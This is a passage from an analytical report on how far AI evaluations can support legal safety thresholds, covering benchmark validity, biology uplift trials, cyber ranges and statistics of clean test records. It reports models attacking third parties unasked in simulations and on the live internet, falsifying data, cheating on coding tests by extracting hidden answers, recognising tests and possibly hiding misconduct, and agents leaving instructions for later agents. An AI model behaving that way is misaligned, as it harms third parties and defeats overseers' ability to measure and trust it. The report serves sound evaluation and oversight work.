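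Caban's proposed minimum levels of agreement are more practical. He would accept an alpha of 0.67 for exploratory work and 0.70 for scoring safety, but require 0.80 where a score decides whether a developer may release a model or has complied with the law. The 0.67 comes from Krippendorff's own guidance, and the 0.70 is a round number. An alpha of 0.80 may be hard to reach with automated graders. In one study that Caban cites, two humans agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.84, while the best automated grader, a single AI model, agreed with them at 0.57. A text-matching program reached 0.05, barely better than chance.

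Human experts can also disagree. When three psychiatrists rated AI answers about mental health, their agreement was worse than chance (alpha = −0.20). In such cases, Caban advises accepting that nobody has defined the thing being graded well enough, rather than lowering the standard. A law that used terms such as "expert-level help" in a test would need a marking guide that experts could agree on.

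High agreement between marks doesn't make them correct. A program that marks answers about the capital of France by looking for the word "Paris" will give the same answer the same mark every time, but it will also accept an answer that says Paris is not the capital.

### Official guidance

*Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, a draft guide from NIST, addresses many of these issues. NIST published it in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. Its three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The guide is voluntary and covers only automated benchmarks, though NIST expects to write other guides.

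In its July 2026 guide, which builds on NIST's, the International Network asks evaluators to run several trials per question, report standard errors or intervals, and use a power analysis to decide how many questions they need. It distinguishes average performance from worst-case figures, which it considers suitable for assessing risk. In the glossary, it describes preregistration as best practice. Evaluators would agree on the experiments and even draft the report before getting access to the model, which would make it harder to choose a harness or grader after seeing the scores.

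Neither the International Network nor NIST has written a pass rule for legislators. The Network's guide does not cover how to interpret results, and NIST holds that no single formula suits every evaluation and that evaluators must choose a method that fits their goals. Whoever sets a legal limit would therefore have to specify the confidence level, the number of questions and runs, the harness and budget, and whether the limit applies to the score or to its upper bound.

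## Does the test measure the danger the law is about?

A legislator could specify the confidence level, the number of questions, the harness and the pass rule, and still set the limit on the wrong quantity. AI laws are about harms, such as an attack with a virus or a model that nobody can shut down. A test measures something narrower, such as the share of biology questions a model answers correctly. Anyone who relies on the score therefore needs an argument that connects the questions to the harm. Researchers call this connection construct validity.

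### From biology questions to an attack

If a model answers 60% of a set of difficult virology questions correctly and an official concludes from this that the model makes a biological attack more likely, the official has made at least five inferences.

| Inference | How it could fail | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The score reflects knowledge of laboratory virology | The answer key is wrong, the model memorised the answers, or the questions cover only part of the subject | Expert checks of the questions, searches for memorised answers, a map of what the questions cover |
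| A novice can get that knowledge out of the model | Novices ask poor questions and can't recognise a wrong answer | Experiments in which novices answer questions with and without the model |
| Better answers lead to better laboratory work | Manual skill is the real obstacle, or one confident error costs weeks | Randomised trials in a laboratory |
| Success at a harmless procedure carries over to a weapon | An attacker must also obtain materials, equip a laboratory and complete every stage in order | Studies of the whole process with harmless substitutes, and the history of weapons programmes |
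| More capable people means more attacks | Few of the people who gain the ability want to use it | Intelligence about intentions, and expert forecasts |

A provider that reports only a quiz score has evidence for part of the first inference and has assumed the rest.

Psychologists developed the idea of construct validity for things nobody can observe directly, such as personality. Caban describes three kinds of evidence for it. Content validity is whether the questions cover the whole subject or only the part that is easy to mark. Criterion validity is whether the score matches an outside measure, such as success in a laboratory. The third kind comes from comparing tests. Scores on a test of dangerous biological knowledge should agree with scores on other tests of that knowledge, and should not simply rise and fall with scores in mathematics or law.

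Scores on many benchmarks appear highly correlated across domains, according to METR's post on the biology trial. A legal limit on a biology score could therefore work as a limit on general ability, and catch any strong model regardless of how much it would help an attacker.

### How benchmark designers support their claims

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how well researchers justify what their benchmarks measure. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and an AI model screened out papers that didn't fit, leaving 522. Twenty-nine experts checked those by hand and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, a reviewer recorded what the designers wanted to measure,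 which tasks they used, how they scored the answers and what they claimed.

About 78% of the papers defined what they measured, but the reviewers classed 48% of those definitions as contested. "Harmlessness" is a typical example. Two laboratories can measure it, get different results and each be right by its own definition. This is a serious problem for a statute that uses such a word without defining it.

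Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, while 41% used at least some artificial ones. More than a quarter chose questions at least partly because they were easy to obtain. Bean and colleagues illustrate the risk of this with AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score on AIME would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

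Only 53% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and 31% compared their results with a more realistic setting. A regulator would probably care most about that comparison, because it is the closest most benchmarks come to evidence about behaviour outside the test. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Some benchmarks also measure things that their designers did not intend. About a fifth require answers in a fixed format, which can itself be hard for a model. A model that gets the biology right but misplaces a bracket then receives the same mark as one that gets the biology wrong. Bean and colleagues recommend testing the formatting skill separately or allowing retries.

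Their percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the papers, and their average chance-corrected agreement was 0.52, below the 0.67 that Caban would accept even for exploratory work, though he set that level for a different statistic. Whether a definition is "contested" is a matter of judgement. The sample consists of academic benchmarks up to 2024, most of them unrelated to catastrophic risks, so it can't show how good developers' private tests for such risks are. But the sample does show that publication at a leading conference is weak evidence that a benchmark is valid.

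### What 194,955 questions cover

Caban cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions as showing that several capabilities central to loss of control receive "zero coverage across the entire public benchmark corpus". But *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025), the paper that reports this analysis, covers only six benchmarks, and the "entire benchmark corpus" in its abstract means those six.

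They started with the 13 capabilities and nine propensities that the EU's Code of Practice lists as relevant to systemic risk. They then searched the public documents of five large developers for commonly used benchmarks, and selected those whose questions might be relevant to those capabilities and propensities. The largest were MMLU, which contributed 115,700 exam-style questions in 57 subjects, and BBQ, with 58,492 questions about social bias.

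To match the questions to the legal categories, experts labelled a sample of 597 questions with every capability and propensity each one tested. Three AI models did the same task. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed most closely with the experts, with a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, so Prandi and colleagues used it to label the whole collection.

On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to present false information as fact (hallucination) and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. One question could count towards several categories. In the whole collection, 17 questions tested knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, 31 tested offensive cyber skills and five tested autonomy. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, replicate or improve itself, or automate AI research. These abilities are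 central to the Code's definition of loss of control, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes and which covers humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

The choice of benchmarks explains part of the result. Prandi and colleagues left out coding benchmarks as irrelevant to safety, although skill at coding clearly matters for hacking and for AI research. The six benchmarks also leave out SecureBio's test, although it appears in their own table of tests that developers use and both OpenAI and Anthropic reported it. This omission must have lowered the count of questions about biological threats. They also acknowledge that developers commission confidential tests from organisations such as METR.

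Counting questions is a poor way to look for some of these abilities. To test whether a model can evade oversight, an evaluator would give it an agent task in a sandbox, with a monitor and a reason to get around that monitor. So a collection of mostly exam questions was always likely to score zero on such abilities.

Some of the labels are also too broad. A wrong answer to a factual question counted as a hallucination, which put 88,648 MMLU questions in that category, even though a model may simply not know the answer. When Prandi and colleagues grouped the categories into the Code's four main risks, harmful manipulation appeared to have 88% coverage, but nearly all of that came from questions about hallucination and bias. Only 642 questions were about manipulating, persuading or deceiving people.

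The check against human experts can't show how well the AI classifier recognises rare categories. If 17 questions in 194,955 concern weapons of mass destruction, a sample of 597 would contain about 0.05 of them on average, so the experts and the classifier probably never saw one. Prandi and colleagues argue that the zero counts would hold even if the classifier made many errors. They are probably right, because people who write exam questions have little reason to ask about self-replication, but the kappa figures don't prove it.

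A provider can't use scores on these six benchmarks as evidence about loss of control, and an official should reject a report that relies on them for this. The study doesn't support the broader claim that nobody tests for these abilities.

### Faulty questions and memorised answers

Even a benchmark on the right subject can have bad questions. Two OpenAI audits give unusually detailed figures on this problem in coding tests. Coding is not a catastrophic risk in itself, but OpenAI tracks autonomous software engineering under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, and uses evaluation results in its safety decisions.

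The 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified come from real open-source software projects. The model gets a description of a fault and the surrounding code, and writes a repair. Hidden tests then check whether the repair works. Three engineers checked each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second check of the 138 problems that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the hidden tests required details of one particular solution and so rejected other correct ones. One test, for example, required a function name that the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description hadn't asked for.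 The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

OpenAI audited problems that a model had trouble with, which are more likely to be faulty, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the 500, but the true share could be higher because nobody rechecked the other 362. Choosing problems this way also tends to miss the opposite fault, a test so lax that it accepts a wrong answer, because models would usually pass it.

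If no model could solve the 82 faulty problems honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%, which left very little room for real improvement. Yet GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, the model's written reasoning included a setting that the hidden tests required but the description didn't specify, along with the approximate software version that had introduced it.

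A test is contaminated if the model saw its questions or answers during training. OpenAI checked for this by having GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. GPT-5 had the answers and might have revealed them, so a second AI model checked the clearest cases for leaks. OpenAI doesn't report how many problems each model had memorised, so readers can't adjust the scores for contamination.

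OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited that one too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best models had gone from solving 23.3% of the test's 731 public tasks to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents working with a human researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while a separate review by software engineers, five per task, put the number at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. As with the first audit, reviewers did not examine the tasks that the filter had passed.

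A score of 80.3% means the best model passed about 587 tasks. Only 531 tasks are sound by the lower count of broken ones, and 482 by the higher. The model must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks, and perhaps more than 100. Lax tests, which the engineers found in 9.4% of the benchmark, explain some of these passes. Others may have come from copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the test because some models took solutions from the projects' recorded histories.

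OpenAI has an interest in blaming the test when its models fail. But it published examples that anyone can check, and its second audit contradicted advice OpenAI had given earlier.

Tests that reject correct work make a model look weaker than it is, so a dangerous model could fall below a legal limit. Contamination and lax tests make a model look stronger than it is, so the limit could restrict a harmless one. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. Before attaching a threshold to a benchmark, a regulator could at least require experts to check a random sample of its questions, including those that models pass.

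OpenAI now favours privately written tests, which are less likely to end up in a model's training data. But engineers could find the faults in earlier benchmarks because they had access to the problems and the hidden tests. A government that used a classified benchmark would therefore need independent reviewers with clearance to check it for faults.

### From the quiz to the laboratory

The second and third inferences in the table concern people, and researchers have now tested both. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), from the research division of the American company Scale AI, compared novices who had access to AI models with novices who had only the internet. Its headline result is 4.16 times greater accuracy, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a little more than threefold.

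On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 troubleshooting questions by SecureBio, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with AI. Expert virologists had averaged 22% on portions of the same test, according to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, while recent models working without a human scored 55–61%. The novices may not have used those models, but the gap suggests that they miss a good deal of the knowledge a model could give them. On one other benchmark, of long-form virology tasks, AI gave no advantage.

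A person who has read a correct answer still has to do the work it describes. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps novices do such work in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone first had four hours of training in how to use AI.

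The participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 sessions of four hours. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. The three tasks in the core sequence modelled how somebody would build a virus from its genetic code: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a modified virus with a fluorescent marker. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each one came from.

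Four people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), against five without it (6.6%). Chance could easily produce such a difference. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

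Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later fitted a statistical model that pooled the results of all five tasks in the study. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI reducing the chance of success by a quarter and with AI multiplying it by more than two and a half. They put the probability of some benefit at about 86%. This analysis is less secure than the main comparison because the researchers chose it after the low completion rates became apparent.

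The trial was too small to settle the question. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed without AI, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing the core sequence, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. It could therefore have found no significant difference even if AI had a real and worrying effect.

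The trial is more informative about percentage points than about ratios. For the core sequence, a standard method for comparing two proportions (Newcombe's) gives a 95% interval for the uplift of about −10 to +7 points. The example risk tier, which starts at 20 points, or 15 with a safety margin, would therefore lie well outside the interval. For growing cells alone, the interval is about −2 to +28 points, so the trial would not settle whether the tier applies.

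But percentage points are a poor measure when success is rare. If a model raised novices' success rate from 1% to 5%, the uplift would be only four points, but a large group of would-be attackers would produce five times as many successes. A rule about rare, catastrophic outcomes should therefore also limit the ratio of the two success rates, even though measuring it takes much larger trials.

### What a regulator could conclude

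The trial supports the fairly limited conclusion that AI models from mid-2025, with their safety filters switched off, did not give novices a large absolute advantage in completing this workflow within eight weeks. An official could also conclude that biology quiz scores were a poor guide to that outcome. Experts and experienced forecasters, who knew about those scores, had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without it.

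The result does not show that current models are safe. The trial ran from June to August 2025 with the best models that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered at the time, and the results appeared in February 2026. According to METR, the project took four people more than a year, and four new leading models came out while it was running. It cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million METR gives for one well-known biology benchmark. Earlier hands-on studies had at most ten participants.

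No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared yet. The nearest thing is *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a new analysis of the conversations from the old trial. It reports that the models often gave wrong advice, for example about which pieces of DNA to use and how to join them. Wrong advice, as well as a lack of practical skill, therefore held the novices back. The paper also reports that newer models are more accurate.

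If bad advice was a large part of the problem, the trial's reassuring result is already out of date. But this evidence again concerns the quality of answers, which the trial showed can be a poor guide to results in the lab. Participants in both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that some of the difficulty was with techniques that are easier to learn by watching than by reading. A regulator could reasonably presume that newer models give more uplift than those of 2025, and leave developers to show otherwise with a new trial.

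The participants may also have used the models badly, since two in five of those with AI never uploaded a picture of their experiment. But people who used the models more did not clearly do better at growing cells. METR's post recommends trials every six months, which would include newer models. Its author accepts, however, that these are enough only if a developer can tighten a model's safeguards after release, which is impossible once people have downloaded its parameters.

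A model that does little for a novice might do much more for a small skilled team, because a trained biologist can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. METR expects trials with experts to be considerably harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at original research is difficult to define.

The remaining inferences, from laboratory work to an attack, have much weaker support. Hong and colleagues made the procedure easier than a real attempt by simplifying some tasks and not requiring participants to obtain their own materials or set up a laboratory. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), however, argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so a difficult workflow may overstate the obstacles. They work at SecureBio, which sells biological evaluations, but whether their argument holds depends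 on which route an attacker would choose.

There is little evidence except judgement for the final step, from ability to attacks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical finding of fivefold uplift in a future version of the trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their forecasts converged after they learned the trial's results and saw each other's answers, but agreement does not guarantee accuracy, and forecasters had already overestimated what AI would do in the laboratory.

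## Can an evaluation show that a model is safe?

An evaluation, even a large and recent one, is better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't. If a model completes a simulated cyberattack, it has that ability, at least under the conditions of the test. If it fails, it may still have the ability but need different prompts, better tools or a larger computing budget to show it. Similarly, evaluators may catch a model lying, but they can't conclude from a hundred honest answers that it never lies.

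Zero Energy, a simulated company network, is the hardest hacking test that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built. To solve it, a model has to take administrative control of the company's research systems, and AISI did not plant a way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In December, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

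The successes prove that both Astra models can do this under favourable conditions. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security staff were watching the network, and a configuration error let the models start further inside it than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But he added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

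GPT-5.6 Sol's failures prove much less, because the model might have succeeded with more help. AISI acknowledges that a better harness, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve results on this test.

Further work can overturn a finding that a system has no exploitable weaknesses. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how US government testers found two weaknesses in one of the company's products and at first thought attackers couldn't exploit them. After more analysis, the testers combined the weaknesses with another technique in an attack that succeeded about half the time.

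### Unrequested attacks in a simulation

In September 2026, AISI published a positive finding about the propensities of GPT-6 Astra, which it had tested before the model's release. The institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other AI models generated the response to every action, so Astra couldn't reach any real system.

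GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) in 29.2% of runs. Nobody had asked it to, and the software was outside the scope of the test. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

The finding shows that Astra, without its cyber safeguards, sometimes attacks third parties in a simulation when its own task is hard enough. It does not show that the released product does so in 29.2% of sessions. AISI had switched off the classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous activity, and few users give a model tasks like AISI's. To estimate the rate for the released product, an official would need to multiply three figures:

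(share of sessions that resemble the test) × (share of those in which the model attacks) × (share of attacks that the safeguards miss)

AISI measured only how often the model attacks. Suppose, for illustration, that one session in 10,000 resembles the test and the safeguards miss one attack in 100. The product would then complete about 0.3 attacks per million sessions, or about 15 if the safeguards missed half of the attacks. A regulator concerned with the product would therefore also need a test with the safeguards on and data on how people use the product.

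The attack rate also depends on the instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, gives results from AISI's test for two sets of instructions. Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. Clearer instructions cut the rate by a factor of 30 but did not eliminate the behaviour. The 12% and the later 29.2% don't establish a trend, because the test or the counting method may have changed between them.

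AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its results. Astra's written reasoning often mentioned that its surroundings might be simulated, and it sometimes pointed out mistakes in the simulation. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly concluded that it is in a simulation, the finding is much less worrying.

Models can be wrong about whether they are in a test. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 correctly concluded that it was on the live internet, but then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. Mythos 5 was one of three Claude models that gained unauthorised access to real organisations in Anthropic's tests.

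There is also evidence from the live internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents running on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine AISI cyber test. OpenAI points out that nobody had told the agents explicitly how they could and couldn't use the internet, which may have contributed. Still, Sol took two unsanctioned actions in reality, despite a much lower attack rate than Astra in the simulation.

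OpenAI's tests rank the two models in the opposite order. In one of them, OpenAI gave each model extremely hard hacking problems and planted a second target, a honeypot, in the surrounding infrastructure. At the maximum level of reasoning effort, Sol made a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of cases, and Astra never did. Like AISI's test, this one combined a very hard task with an opportunity to attack something outside it, and OpenAI also ran it without cyber safeguards. Yet which model an official judged safer would depend on which of the two results they saw. If a clean result on one test doesn't carry over to such a similar one, it is weak evidence of how a model will behave in situations nobody has tested.

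### The most that a clean record can show

Even if the tests were perfectly representative, a clean record would leave room for rare failures. Let *p* be the chance of failure in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of getting *n* clean ones in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians usually set this chance at 5%:

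(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a model completes 1,000 trials without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. This is an upper limit with 95% confidence, and the true rate may be much lower or even zero. Lowering the limit to one failure in a million would take about three million trials without a failure. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, and three million runs at that price would cost about $500 million.

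Results from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, show why the number of trials matters. OpenAI's system card reports that Apollo gave models a simulated research task and checked whether they falsified data labels. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100 runs, and Astra in 17 of 10,000 (0.17%). If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had about an 84% chance of seeing no falsification. In another 20,000 runs, the prompts explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, and Astra falsified nothing. By the same formula, the true rate in that version of the task could still be as high as 150 per million.

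OpenAI ran a larger test with 54,218 tasks that its staff had previously given to Codex, its coding agent. An AI monitor rated any misconduct from 0 to 4, where 4 meant that the behaviour was part of a broader misaligned plan. Astra received no rating of 4, so the formula gives an upper limit of about 55 such ratings per million tasks.

That limit applies only to failures the monitor would have flagged. If the monitor catches only a share *s* of the real failures, the limit rises to 3/(*sn*). If it misses half of them, the limit would be about 110 per million. A developer that reports finding no failures should therefore also report how often its monitor catches failures that testers have planted.

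### Why real use is not a series of independent trials

The formula assumes that each trial is an independent draw from the situations the model will encounter after release, which is rarely true of tests. An evaluator might get 1,000 trials by running 20 scenarios 50 times each. If the model fails only in certain kinds of scenario, the repetitions add little, and the evaluator has in effect tested 20 cases. Passing 20 independent scenarios is compatible with failing in up to 14% of the situations the model will encounter after release.

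Failures after release aren't independent. Every user of a model gets the same parameters, so whatever makes one copy fail tends to make the others fail too. A failure rate of 0.3% could mean incidents spread evenly over time, or no incidents for months and then thousands in a day, after somebody publishes a prompt that defeats the safeguards. In AISI's incident on the live internet, one agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them.

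An average failure rate is even less useful when someone is attacking the system, because attackers look for the inputs that work. OpenAI tested Astra against indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would have about an 88% chance of at least one success. Gray Swan, a company that specialises in such attacks, used a harder set of 1,810 selected attacks. It estimated that 15 attempts per scenario would succeed at least once in 8.5% of scenarios for Astra and 27.0% for Sol.

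OpenAI's Codex test is closer to ordinary use than most because it started from tasks that people had actually set, but it still differs from use after release. OpenAI kept the earlier conversation fixed and had Astra produce only the last turn, so the test couldn't show how small errors might build up over a long task. An AI model also simulated the tools' responses, and the simulation was fairly convincing. When OpenAI asked another model to pick the real record from pairs of real and simulated ones, it wrongly picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. OpenAI also warns that outside customers use its models differently from its own staff.

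A test can also be harder than ordinary use. OpenAI wrote many of its other tests around situations where earlier models had behaved badly, so the failure rates on those tests overstate the rate in ordinary use. Having no failures on very hard cases is therefore stronger evidence of safety than having none on easy ones. But the developer can only make cases hard in ways that somebody has thought of. AISI built its supply-chain test from past incidents, and says that finding new kinds of failure remains an urgent and open problem.

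### Weak elicitation and safety margins

A model may fail a capability test because the testers did not put in enough effort. GPT-6 Astra's successful runs on Zero Energy took a median of 42.6 hours. An evaluator who stopped every run after 24 hours would have recorded at least half of them as failures, and might have concluded that the model was unreliable at such attacks. AISI has found more generally that raising the limit on computing changes both a model's measured capability and how fast AI appears to be improving.

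The safety margin that the Code of Practice requires is meant to cover whatever the testers missed, so a developer has to justify its size. It could compare the score it first reported for each of its older models with the best score anyone later achieved with the same model. If outsiders once raised a score by 20 points, a margin of 15 is too small. This record would be imperfect, because people soon stop trying to improve an obsolete model's score, but it would be a better basis for the margin than an arbitrary round number.

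A margin in percentage points is useless when a model scores zero. GPT-5.6 Sol solved nothing on Zero Energy, so its score was below any threshold a developer might have chosen, with or without a margin. GPT-6 Astra solved every run it finished. Easier tasks of the same kind can give an earlier warning. The security company Irregular grades its hacking challenges as Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra improved substantially on the three lower levels but solved no Elite challenge. A cautious rule would require the safeguards for Elite-level ability as soon as a model does well on the Hard challenges.

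OpenAI applied similar caution before it released Astra. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities, the highest level in its policy. It strengthened its internal controls without waiting for proof. By the release on 3 September, it had concluded that Astra did reach that level. OpenAI reports, for example, that Astra found several flaws in a hardened operating system and combined them to take full control.

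"Cannot rule out" is a good standard for a regulator to copy, because uncertainty then counts against the developer. But it can become too strict, since no test rules out a capability completely. The regulator would have to specify how much effort evaluators must put into eliciting a capability, and what skills they need, before the capability counts as ruled out for practical purposes.

### One model, three time horizons

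When a model cheats on an evaluation, it can be unclear even whether the result overstates or understates the model's ability. METR expresses a model's ability in software work as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

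Sol often exploited faults in the test or used forbidden methods. In one case, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) found more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. Sol's measured time horizon therefore depended on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
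|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure assumes that Sol could not have solved any of those tasks honestly, and counting it as success assumes that it could have solved them all. The truth is probably in between, but the two estimates differ by a factor of more than 20. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks.

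A law that restricted models with a time horizon above 40 hours would therefore exempt Sol or restrict it depending on how cheating is scored, which most legislators would not think to specify. AISI found cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capability, so the problem extends beyond METR's tasks. A threshold needs a rule for cheating, and evaluators should report the score both with and without cheating counted. If the two scores fall on different sides of the limit, the test has not shown whether the model exceeds it.

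METR still judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, both of which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. When METR reached a similar conclusion about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025, it could still cite a measured time horizon of about 2 hours 42 minutes (range 75 to 350 minutes). The judgement about Sol may well be right, but METR's own measurement was no longer the main evidence for it.

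### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that somebody is testing it. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models to avoid covert misconduct, such as secretly breaking a rule. In their tests, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. But models also misbehaved less when they recognised a test, so some of the improvement may have come from evaluation awareness.

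Measured rates of evaluation awareness have since become high. In Apollo's tests, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest level of reasoning effort and 50.6% at the highest. GPT-5.5's rate at the second-highest level was 27.7%. Apollo had only three days for its tests. It concluded that the low rates of misconduct it observed were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

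More realistic tests help. In the test with real Codex tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases, far less than in Apollo's tests. The rate was 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original records, which came from several models. When OpenAI compared Astra and Sol only on tasks where neither had shown awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer ratings of 3, the level for serious misconduct that a reasonable user would strongly object to.

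These figures count only awareness that a model writes down. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misconduct than Sol's did. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra shows even more signs of awareness. He argues that if tests become more misleading over time, a model that scores about the same as its predecessor is probably less safe. His conclusion follows if awareness mostly hides misconduct, but awareness can also cause misconduct when a model behaves carelessly because it thinks nothing is at stake.

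OpenAI suggests that if a model reasons about being graded or monitored during a test, evaluators should treat the test as if the model had seen its questions in training. An evaluator could discard the affected runs. But if 20,000 runs produced no failures and half showed awareness of being tested, discarding that half would double the upper limit on the failure rate, from 150 to 300 per million. The remaining runs might also not be typical, because a model is more likely to miss the signs of a test in some situations than in others.

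METR found Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed and reported it, and would presumably notice worse misconduct. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR could become more concerned, because the model might have learned to evade detection. Ten weeks after METR's report, OpenAI released Astra, which behaved much better than Sol in OpenAI's tests.

Good test results can be worrying as well as bad ones, because better training and better concealment could produce the same score. METR argues that evaluators therefore need more than the results. The two causes would leave different traces in a company's training records, internal incidents and monitoring logs. METR says that tests before release can't establish which has happened, because evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

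### Can a safety case fill the gap?

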